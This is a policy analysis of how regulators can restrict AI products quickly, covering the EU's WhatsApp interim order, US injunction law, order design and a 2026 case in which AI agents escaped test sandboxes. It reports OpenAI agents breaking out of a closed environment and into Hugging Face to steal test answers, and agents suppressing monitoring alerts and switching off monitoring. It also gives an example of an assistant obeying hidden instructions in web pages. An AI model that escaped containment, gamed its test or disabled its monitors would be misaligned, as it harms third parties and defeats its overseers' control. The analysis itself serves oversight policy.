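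Meta announced in October 2025 that it would ban rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. The European Commission opened an investigation in December, sent Meta formal objections in February 2026 and a further set in April, and ordered it in June to restore rivals' access within five working days (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta said it would appeal and called the decision "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

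The WhatsApp order was slow partly because the Commission heard Meta first and had to revise its case when Meta changed its policy. Competition law also required the Commission to show a risk of serious *and irreparable* harm, a stricter test than the risk of serious damage required by Article 5(3). The Commission had used its interim power under the current competition rules only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. But a competition case need not take this long. In December 2025, before the ban took full effect, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the same policy.

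### What American authorities can do without a court

US regulators that can stop a product immediately usually have that power because the product needs a licence or is of a specific kind, such as a medical device. California's DMV could suspend Cruise because driverless cars need its permission to use public roads. The FDA can order the maker of a medical device, including one that uses AI, to stop distributing it if there is a reasonable probability that it would cause serious harm or death. The company gets a hearing within ten days of the order. The national-security order against Anthropic in June 2026 also took effect without a court's approval.

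General chatbots need no licence, and the agencies that deal with them have weaker powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can issue a binding order by itself only at the end of an administrative case or with the company's agreement. To act faster, it has to go to a federal court. State attorneys general face similar limits. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January 2026, but only a court could have compelled xAI to obey it. California's SB 53 allows fines but gives no one the power to suspend a model.

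The usual request to a court is for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the judge decides the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a party seeking one from a federal court must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
- irreparable harm is likely without the order;
- the balance of hardship favours it;
- the order is in the public interest.

Government agencies often face an easier test. When the FTC sues, the judge weighs its chance of winning against the public and private interests, and the FTC doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. In California, if a law expressly allows injunctions and the state will probably win, courts presume that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

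A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and without hearing the other side if the danger is immediate. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. The harder part for a regulator is gathering enough evidence, because the company holds most of it. A developer may also argue that an order about its chatbot's answers restricts free speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, which left the question open.

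### What an order should name

Companies can change a product faster than a regulator can redraft an order. Meta changed its WhatsApp terms twice during the Commission's case, offering access for a fee in March and free access for one month in May, according to Hancock in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. If the Commission had ordered Meta only to lift the October ban, the fee would have satisfied the order while keeping rivals out. The Commission instead specified the result, which was access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The full decision, published in October 2026, explains why the fee did not restore meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

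An order on an AI model can name a version, a behaviour or a function:

| The order names | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version | Withdraw the snapshot of 4 May | Easy to check | The next version may have the same fault |
| A behaviour | Stop recommending dangerous doses | Also covers later versions | Needs a test and a pass mark |
| A function | Switch off image editing | Covers later versions and is easy to check | Blocks harmless uses too |

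An order should target a version if the fault came with one update and an earlier version lacked it. In most other cases, naming only the version lets the company replace it and say the problem is solved. Restricting a function is easier because companies can often switch off a tool without changing the model's weights, and it is narrower than banning the whole product. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, which they could do themselves. They could have targeted only its image tool if they had had a way to make xAI disable it.

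Behaviour is the hardest to name well. No developer can guarantee that a model will never give a dangerous answer, so an order that demands perfection amounts to a ban. Suppose the Commission is dealing with a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses and has a prima facie breach to rely on. Its order could require the following:

- From 18:00 on Friday, the company must not offer personal advice on doses to people in the EU through any version of the model, including later ones.
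- The company may resume once a version gives no dangerous answer in 3,000 test conversations chosen by the AI Office.
- The order expires after 30 days unless the Commission renews it.

The first condition applies to a function, so an update does not end the restriction. The second applies to a behaviour and gives the company a way to have the restriction lifted. The number 3,000 comes from a rule of thumb in statistics: if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Passing all 3,000 tests would therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000. If people asked 300,000 dosing questions a day, that rate could still mean up to 300 dangerous answers daily, so the pass mark has to depend on how many people use the product.

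The test conversations should also change each round, or the company could train the model to pass them. A regulator should run its own tests, as the Grok case shows. After X announced restrictions on the chatbot, Reuters reporters found that it still made sexualised images of people in most of their attempts.

A company could reasonably object to an indefinite order covering future versions, because the Commission has no evidence about versions that do not exist yet. The objection is much weaker if the company can end the order by passing a test. In American courts, federal rules also require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. An order not to release unsafe models would fail that requirement, but an order not to let users undress people in photographs would probably meet it.

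### Rollbacks

A rollback is often the fastest remedy, since the company already has the earlier version and knows how it behaves. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the previous version of GPT-4o. A rollback is also easier to justify legally than a new design. Ribera defended the WhatsApp order by stressing that it required Meta only to return to its earlier practice.

However, the earlier version may have its own faults, such as an unfixed security hole or worse responses to people in distress, so a regulator should ask for a comparison of the two versions before choosing. If the older version has been out of use for months, the company may also need time to find enough computers to run it for everyone.

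When a developer rolls back a faulty model in its own app, the faulty version may keep running in other businesses' software or on cloud companies' servers. An order should therefore list every way people can access that version and require the developer to pass the instruction on to those companies. The developer may not be able to make a cloud company comply, in which case the regulator might need to order that company directly.

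### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run on computers that the developer does not control and often cannot identify. The developer can stop offering the files, and an authority may be able to make websites remove them and cloud companies stop running the models, but these steps don't delete the copies that people already have. CCIA Europe gave open-source models as its main example of where interim measures could be "technically unworkable".

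The AI Act's terms also fit downloaded models badly. Article 93 allows the Commission to request the recall of a model, but the Act defines recall only for AI systems. It means having the system returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled, and a company cannot do any of these to a copy on someone else's computer.

Whether surviving copies of a model undermine an order depends on the harm. Italy's order against DeepSeek concerned personal data that users sent to the company. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, but people who run the model on their own computers send the company nothing, so those copies did not defeat the order's purpose. If the danger is that a model helps people design a weapon, every copy carries the full risk, and users can often remove the model's safeguards by retraining it.

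For open-weight models, the power to keep a model off the market is most useful before the weights are released. To use it then, the Commission would need a prima facie breach before the release, such as a missing risk assessment, and would have to know that the release was coming. Providers must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or when they know it will, which may give it some warning. After the release, a regulator can still slow the model's spread by stopping large hosts from offering it, since most people do not have the hardware to run the biggest models themselves.

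### Businesses that depend on the model

Legal research tools and hospital note-taking software may be built on another company's model, and they would stop working if that model suddenly became unavailable. CCIA Europe argued against interim measures because they could affect a broad range of such applications. Uuk saw the same dependence as a reason for interim measures, because a faulty model can spread harm through all of those applications at once.

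Italy's order against ChatGPT gives some idea of how disruptive such an order can be. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub, a website for sharing code, to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block also rose, so part of the recovery probably came from people evading the order. The disruption would be worse for a hospital whose software had the model built in, because its doctors could not switch to another model by themselves.

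Regulators can limit this damage by restricting only as much of the model's function as is needed to remove the danger. They can also exempt listed uses, such as use in a hospital where a clinician checks every answer, or cut off consumers at once but give business customers a few days to move to an earlier version. A few days might be enough for software that already runs on several models, but a medical product may need new tests before its maker can change the model.

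These businesses may also be the first to notice a fault, and the AI Act lets them complain to the AI Office. Uuk warned that many would hesitate to complain because the developer could charge them more or cut off their access in response, and recommended that the Commission keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final regulation protects business secrets and "other confidential information" but does not mention complainants' identities.

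## The 2026 agent break-ins, followed from incident to investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing that summer and attacked three organisations. The European Commission and California have since taken up these cases, which makes a real response time measurable. By early December, neither had restricted either company over the break-ins.

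### From the attack to the latest regulatory step

Most of the July dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI agent reaches the internet from a test environment | −46 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
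| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | 5 |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its involvement publicly | 10 |
| 2 August | The EU's enforcement powers begin | 22 |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information | 44 |
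| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | 81 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins | 95 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that EU proceedings could open in December or January | 146 |

Accounts differ on when the EU first asked for information. Mätzler's analysis of the requests gives 24 August, but Bloomberg dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). There were probably two rounds of requests. On 9 October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the EU's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic of those requests was whether the providers run models in environments that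 the models cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The panel held a special meeting that day on incidents in which companies lose control of models, according to the European Commission.

The October requests seem to have been a follow-up. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether any victims were based in the EU. In response to Bloomberg's December report, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, no proceedings had been reported.

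### Where the 146 days went

| Delay | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the harm and connecting it with the model | 11 to 20 July | 9 |
| Reporting it | 20 to 21 July | 1 |
| Deciding what to do | from 21 July | 136 by 4 December, unfinished |
| Putting a measure into effect | not begun | – |

The decision has taken up 93% of the time so far. The Commission lacked its enforcement powers for the first 12 of those 136 days. It then took 22 days to send its first requests, and another 102 days had passed by 4 December. California sued 118 days after OpenAI's admission, but a court still has to decide the case, so California's response isn't complete either.

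The nine-day detection figure overstates how well OpenAI's monitoring worked. Detection took 55 days if the count starts when an agent first reached the internet. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the problem was. The company repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and the agents were online again within days.

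It is also unclear who alerted whom. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says it learned from its own alert and then notified Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, puts this first on its list of questions for Congress. The answer matters because a company that depends on its victims to detect attacks will miss the ones they don't notice.

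This attack was over by 13 July, too soon for any regulator to have shortened it, so a faster response could only have prevented later ones. According to California's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. It is unclear how many of these incidents happened after July.

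One case cannot show how long regulators usually take, and this one is unusual. The victim was a technology company that used AI to search its security records, and the attackers left more than 17,000 recorded events. A patient who follows bad advice about a dose leaves much less evidence, so detection would probably take longer. But the AI Office was using its powers for the first time and may be quicker in later cases. The public knows about the break-ins only because the companies disclosed them, and undisclosed cases may be quite different.

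### Seven new OpenAI models in the meantime

Between the attack and 24 November, OpenAI launched seven general-purpose models on five dates and announced four smaller updates. The last launch date was the day after California sued. Anthropic had three launch dates in September. It averaged one launch every 26 days over the year, and at that pace it would have had five or six between the attack and 4 December.

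The models behind the Hugging Face attack are going out of use. OpenAI never meant to release the main one, a research prototype, and had deactivated it by 28 July, before the EU's powers began. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, is due to leave ordinary ChatGPT use on 23 December. If the Commission opens proceedings in January, it will be investigating two models that most ChatGPT users can't use. The safety of OpenAI's testing will still matter because the company tests each new model.

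Even officials have had trouble identifying the model. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more openness from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, although OpenAI had already explained that the prototype was for internal use only. The difference matters because some legal duties apply only to models on the market.

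### Did state law require a report?

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the break-in. Three of the four kinds of incident that California's SB 53 makes reportable involve death, injury or damage on a large scale, and nobody was hurt here. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, subject to conditions that Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied to the facts known in July:

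| Condition | For a duty to report | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to get around controls | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, and nothing public showed that they hid it |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke it | The test measured hacking in a closed environment and did not involve attacks on real companies | OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had turned off safeguards |
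| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a real company without human direction | There were no injuries and little financial loss |

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the answer was unclear, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is doubtful because the exclusion covers tests meant to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill.

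The third condition is a bigger obstacle. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and Covino and colleagues think it probably fell below the reporting threshold too. The best reply is that the condition concerns what the incident revealed about future risk. Agents that can break into a well-defended company unaided could do far more damage to a hospital or a power grid.

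OpenAI's August account gives some support to the view that the company had to report. Agents communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, and one reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. But an agent can knowingly break a rule without trying to hide it, so this does not settle whether the agents deceived their developer.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July 2026, so it could not have required a report. Arnold and Llerena found that the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, so a similar incident would raise the same doubts under either law.

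SB 53 would probably have added little here even if it had applied. It would have required OpenAI to send the state not much more than a date and a short summary by early August, and OpenAI published a longer account on 21 July. The law's narrow scope matters more for the incidents OpenAI did not disclose, which number over 50 by California's count.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived it or showed a catastrophic risk. Lawmakers wanted reports to learn such things, so requiring companies to know them before reporting makes little sense. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, expose a failure of safety or security, or reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The duty would extend to unreleased models. A company busy containing an incident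 could send a brief notice and give the details later.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong, that he had worked with the governor on a bill the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, pointed out that the new requirements would cost smaller rivals more than they could easily afford and could protect OpenAI from competition. That is a reason to limit the requirements to developers of the most capable models, but a small developer can also lose control of a dangerous agent.

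### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The EU case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts both companies' break-ins outside the Commission's authority, since both happened during tests. The exemption exists so that developers can experiment without first satisfying a regulator, and testing whether a model can hack is clearly research.

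People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code of Practice requires providers to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and they can hardly do that if they wait until the model is on sale.

The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the prototype. OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, two days before the attack. According to OpenAI, Sol agents repeated part of the intrusion and copied some private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. A model already on sale does not fit an exemption for work done before release. OpenAI could answer that the version it tested had weaker safeguards and was never on the market. The dispute would then depend on whether the two versions of Sol count as one model, which the Code allows.

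It is harder to tell from public information whether Anthropic's model was on sale at the time of the tests. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Euronews described it only as a recent model.

The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply because it excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents ended up in the real world. A court would probably find this argument weaker than the first. The Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI never intended its agents to leave the laboratory.

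If the exemption applies to everything that happens before release, the EU can regulate a model's risks to users but not the risks its testing creates for everyone else. That gap would be serious because companies test their most capable models before release, sometimes with the safeguards turned off. Lawmakers might have to amend the Act to close it.

### Could the Commission have issued an urgent order?

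The Commission gained the power to order interim measures on 10 August, 30 days after the attack. It can use that power only if the matter is urgent and there is a prima facie breach.

By then, the prototype was no longer a danger because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and stopped researchers from using it. The Commission could still have argued that OpenAI's testing was dangerous, whichever model the company tested next. This argument became stronger in August, when OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity risk and that the company had paused some internal work on the model.

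The best evidence of a breach came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its account of the warnings it had missed since May. It launched Astra on 3 September, so the Commission would have had eight days to turn the company's admissions into a prima facie case, two days after sending its first requests for information. A determined regulator could perhaps have managed this, but the research exemption made a breach uncertain, and a court might have struck down the order. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies more than three months later, which suggests it did not think the case was clear.

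Even with a valid order, the Commission might have had little to restrict. Withdrawing the prototype would have protected nobody, because it had no users. Keeping Astra out of the EU would have put pressure on OpenAI, but agents that escaped from a test anywhere in the world could still have attacked a European company. Restricting the testing itself would have been more useful. The Commission could have required OpenAI to stop testing hacking skills with safeguards off until outside experts had confirmed that the agents could not reach the internet, and to report any further escape within 24 hours.

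The power to order interim measures does not clearly allow this. The rules mention keeping a model off the market, but not controlling how a company runs its laboratory. Drug regulators have a closer equivalent in the clinical hold on a trial. The case for such a power may be stronger for AI tests, because Hugging Face did not agree to take a risk, as people who join a drug trial do.

### What California wants from the court

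California can act against OpenAI's testing more directly, but it has to go through a court. Its lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Both are much older than SB 53, and neither depends on whether a model was on the market.

Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company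 also pointed to reports it had published and safeguards it had added.

Both could be right. OpenAI's reply partly supports Bonta's argument, because a known problem is foreseeable. But if the whole industry tests models in much the same way, an order against one company will leave most of the risk in place.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices, remove the nuisance and give up any resulting profits. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, for instance by the number of people misled. The order matters more for public safety than the money, but it could take years unless the state asks for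 a preliminary injunction.

### What the companies did unprompted

Hugging Face contained the attack without help from OpenAI or a regulator. It removed the intruders, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the damaged systems and reported the attack to law enforcement, all before it knew where the agents came from. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked their requests because the records contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers instead. A regulator that orders stricter filters after an attack should therefore exempt the people defending against it.

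OpenAI also acted sooner than the EU could have. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July, eight days after the attack started, and had shut down the prototype by day 17, according to updates to its first announcement (OpenAI (2026)). It delayed some large training runs, tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed its research, and reported the flaw the agents had exploited to the software's maker. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. An interim order would probably not have achieved as much in the same time.

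These measures did not fix everything. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The company also decided for itself which incidents to make public.

Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins and, like OpenAI, gave the AI Office documents before it had to. When KQED investigated in July, they were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others had reported nothing similar. Their models may not have escaped, or the companies may have missed the escapes or kept quiet about them. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that disclose voluntarily face more scrutiny than secretive ones. OpenAI and Anthropic now face possible EU proceedings over incidents they disclosed, which gives the next company that loses control of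 an agent a reason to disclose less.

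## Staff, standing access and agreed triggers for faster action

The European Commission has spent more than four months on the agent break-ins without reaching a decision. Some of that time probably went to questions that a regulator could settle before any incident, such as who will test a model, how testers will get access to it, and how much evidence justifies a first step. A regulator also needs enough people to do the work.

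### How many people do the regulators have?

The unit of the AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Comparable figures for other bodies are hard to find, and they count different things:

| Body | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 people, July 2026 | Only the unit that evaluates advanced models |
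| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 | The whole budget; researchers and engineers only |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | The budget |
| EMA | Roughly 900 people | The whole agency, including approvals and administration |
| FDA drug centre | Over 5,000 people before the 2025 staff cuts | All work on drugs, including approvals and inspections |

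Both drug agencies' staff figures include people who don't work on safety after approval, so the table exaggerates the gap. But the EMA can draw on experts at the national authorities.

Even the AI Office's staff count is uncertain. On 31 July, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Adding them to the existing 36 would have doubled the unit, but in late September the New York Times counted only about 40 people in the AI safety unit, according to Uuk. The three figures probably describe much the same team. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030.

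If five people need 20 working days to evaluate one update, the unit could run seven evaluations at a time with a staff of 36, or about 77 a year, assuming they did nothing else. By the earlier estimate, the companies the Code covers would make 135 to 405 updates a year. With 160 people, the unit could evaluate about 350. Nobody is likely to fund an office that tests every update, so the AI Office has to choose its cases well and start on them quickly.

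The British and American bodies test models but cannot order a company to do anything. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research directorate of a government department. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has had no permanent head for months and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), and the administration recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise the centre's findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, a fast response needs somebody with clear authority to start it.

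### Access before it is needed

The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access and can now demand access, but the rules set no deadline for companies to provide it.

Standing access would settle all this in advance. The company would give the regulator accounts for every version in service and the version before it, along with a register of version numbers, system prompts, tools and filters. Testers could start within an hour of an alarm. Most tests would not require the weights or users' conversations, which limits the damage if somebody steals the regulator's passwords. The accounts should look like ordinary customers' accounts so that the company cannot treat the tests differently.

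The Future Society, a think tank, has proposed something similar, which Tekla Emborg describes in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). Officials would examine the largest developers continuously and work closely with them, much as bank supervisors do, and could order interim measures in urgent cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, favours embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has brought in the research organisations METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

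This at least shows that deep access is practical. But a regulator cannot tell these evaluators what to test, and the company that let them in can presumably end the arrangement. Examiners who spend years with one company may also start to see things its way, so rotating them between companies would help.

### Experts on call

Few officials know both how to attack an AI agent and how to recognise bad medical advice. Hiring specialists for each case may take weeks, because the regulator has to find them, check for conflicts of interest and sign contracts. It could instead do this work once a year and keep a list of approved experts who have agreed their fees and promised to start within a day.

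The AI Office has made a start by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opening channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models (Mätzler). It also has a scientific panel, but the panel has 60 members and votes on alerts, so it is poorly suited to serve as an emergency team.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. But if the developer chooses and pays, an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Some candidates also have other ties to developers; Accenture, for example, announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. A regulator with its own list of experts should exclude them from cases in which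 they have such an interest, and public money should fund the emergency work.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A *trigger* is a condition, published beforehand, that starts a fixed response when somebody reports that it has occurred. Unlike a signal, it doesn't need an expert's judgment before anything happens. The EU's urgent procedure for medicines works partly this way, since a company that stops selling a drug for safety reasons sets off a review.

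No published proposal seems to set out numerical triggers for AI updates. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested new legislation could let CAISSI decide when a pause is warranted. This would give officials discretion but no fixed point at which to act. Emborg wants lawmakers to explore an emergency brake on highly capable AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue more broadly that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to prepare their options now.

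An agreed list might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Trigger | Fixed first step |
|---|---|
| Ten reports in a week of serious injury or loss involving one version | Company sends information within 24 hours |
| An agent leaves a test environment without permission | Company stops that test, keeps all records and sends information within 24 hours |
| Outside testers find a dangerous fault at twice the previous version's rate | Regulator decides within 48 hours whether to restrict the function |

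In this design, a trigger requires the company to answer and the regulator to make a decision, which can be to do nothing. A trigger never restricts a product by itself. The second trigger would have applied on 26 May 2026, when an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a test environment, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU instead learned of the July attack "from a corporate blog".

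### An illustrative response with a clock

The following illustrative sequence combines the three preparations. No authority now works this way. The clock starts when the regulator confirms that a trigger condition has been met.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The regulator alerts the company, which must preserve the version and its records |
| By hour 24 | The company identifies the version, its last changes, its tools, the number of users and any similar cases |
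| Hours 24 to 42 | Staff and two experts from the list try to reproduce the fault; the company gives its side |
| Hour 48 | A named official decides whether to impose a narrow restriction |
| Hour 60 | Any restriction takes effect |
| Days 3 to 12 | Experts test the version, its predecessor and any proposed fix |
| Day 14 | The restriction expires, unless the regulator renews it once, for up to 30 days, with published reasons |

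Suppose a company updates an assistant that shops and pays bills for people. The new version is more likely to obey instructions that criminals hide in web pages, including instructions to send money. People give the assistant 10 million tasks a day, and one in 500,000 ends in a serious loss, so there are 20 victims a day. Two of them report the loss, so the tenth report arrives on day 5.

The company replies within 24 hours that it retrained the model and that payments no longer require a confirming click. The experts already have accounts for both versions, so they test each version on 1,000 web pages with hidden instructions. The new version follows the instructions 24 times, compared with 3 for the old one. At hour 48 the official orders that no version of the assistant may pay anyone in the EU until the user has confirmed the recipient and the amount. The company switches the confirmation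 back on by hour 60, seven and a half days after the release, by which time there have been 150 victims.

On day 6 of the clock, the company offers a retrained version. The experts test it on 3,000 new pages, and it obeys 6 times, a slightly lower rate than the old version's. The regulator lifts the order on day 12.

Now suppose that the regulator had made no preparations. It gets the same ten reports on day 5, but takes 21 days to arrange access, 14 to hire testers and 28 to finish the tests, and the company takes 5 days to comply. The restriction takes effect on day 73, after 1,460 people have lost money. Hiring and access account for about half of the 65.5-day difference, and most of the rest is because the prepared regulator acts on a quick test instead of waiting for the full one.

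In the fast version, 100 of the 150 victims lost their money before the trigger was met. Once a regulator can act in 60 hours, detection is its longest delay, so shortening the legal procedure further would help very little.

The sequence also assumes that the company can switch off one function quickly. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train (The Next Web). A requirement that developers be able to switch off each tool separately would be more useful here. The Commission would also need the power to act without a prima facie breach.

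### Quick orders will often be wrong

Eighteen hours of testing can't establish much, so a regulator that acts on it will sometimes restrict a harmless product. The harm this does depends on how broad the orders are. For example, a regulator might issue ten 14-day orders like the one above, only three of which concern a real fault. If the nuisance of an extra click for all users counts as much as one victim a day, the ten orders do harm equivalent to 140 victims and prevent 840 real losses.

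If the regulator instead withdrew the whole assistant each time, and each day of withdrawal did as much harm as 10 victims, the total would be equivalent to 1,400 victims and the orders would do more harm than good. So the objection holds against quick bans, but not against quick orders that leave most of the product working. The comparison leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which may outlast the order. A regulator that turns out to be wrong should announce it as prominently as it announced the restriction.

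### Companies lose their right to be heard

In the sequence above, the company has less than a day to reply after sending in its information. That is enough time to point out an obvious mistake, such as the wrong version number, but not to commission its own tests. EU product law normally allows at least ten working days.

The company can make its full case in the two weeks after the order, and a different official should decide on renewal, since people are usually reluctant to reverse their own decisions. The expiry date matters most, because it means the regulator must justify any extension. Without it, the company would have to make the case for lifting the restriction.

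More procedure before the order would not always make it fairer. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) say it is essential that companies can contest the Commission's decision that their model poses a systemic risk, but warn that well-funded providers can use this right to delay stricter rules. Urgent orders would face the same problem if a challenge suspended them automatically.

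### Fixed triggers age badly

The AI Act already presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Novelli and colleagues thought in 2024 that smaller, more capable models were rapidly making this threshold obsolete.

A trigger based on a count of reports would become outdated even faster. Suppose the assistant is so widely used that a harmless version attracts three mistaken reports a week from people who lost money some other way. If the regulator watches 30 versions, a single version will reach ten reports in one week by chance about twice a year. If use doubles and mistaken reports double with it, this will happen about 130 times a year, and the unit will spend all its time on false alarms.

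A trigger based on reports per million tasks, or on a comparison with the previous version, would work better as use grows. It still would not cover a new kind of harm. Lawmakers should therefore specify only the types of trigger and let the regulator revise the numbers every year. The regulator also needs to stay free to act when no trigger has fired, or companies will learn to stay just below the limits.

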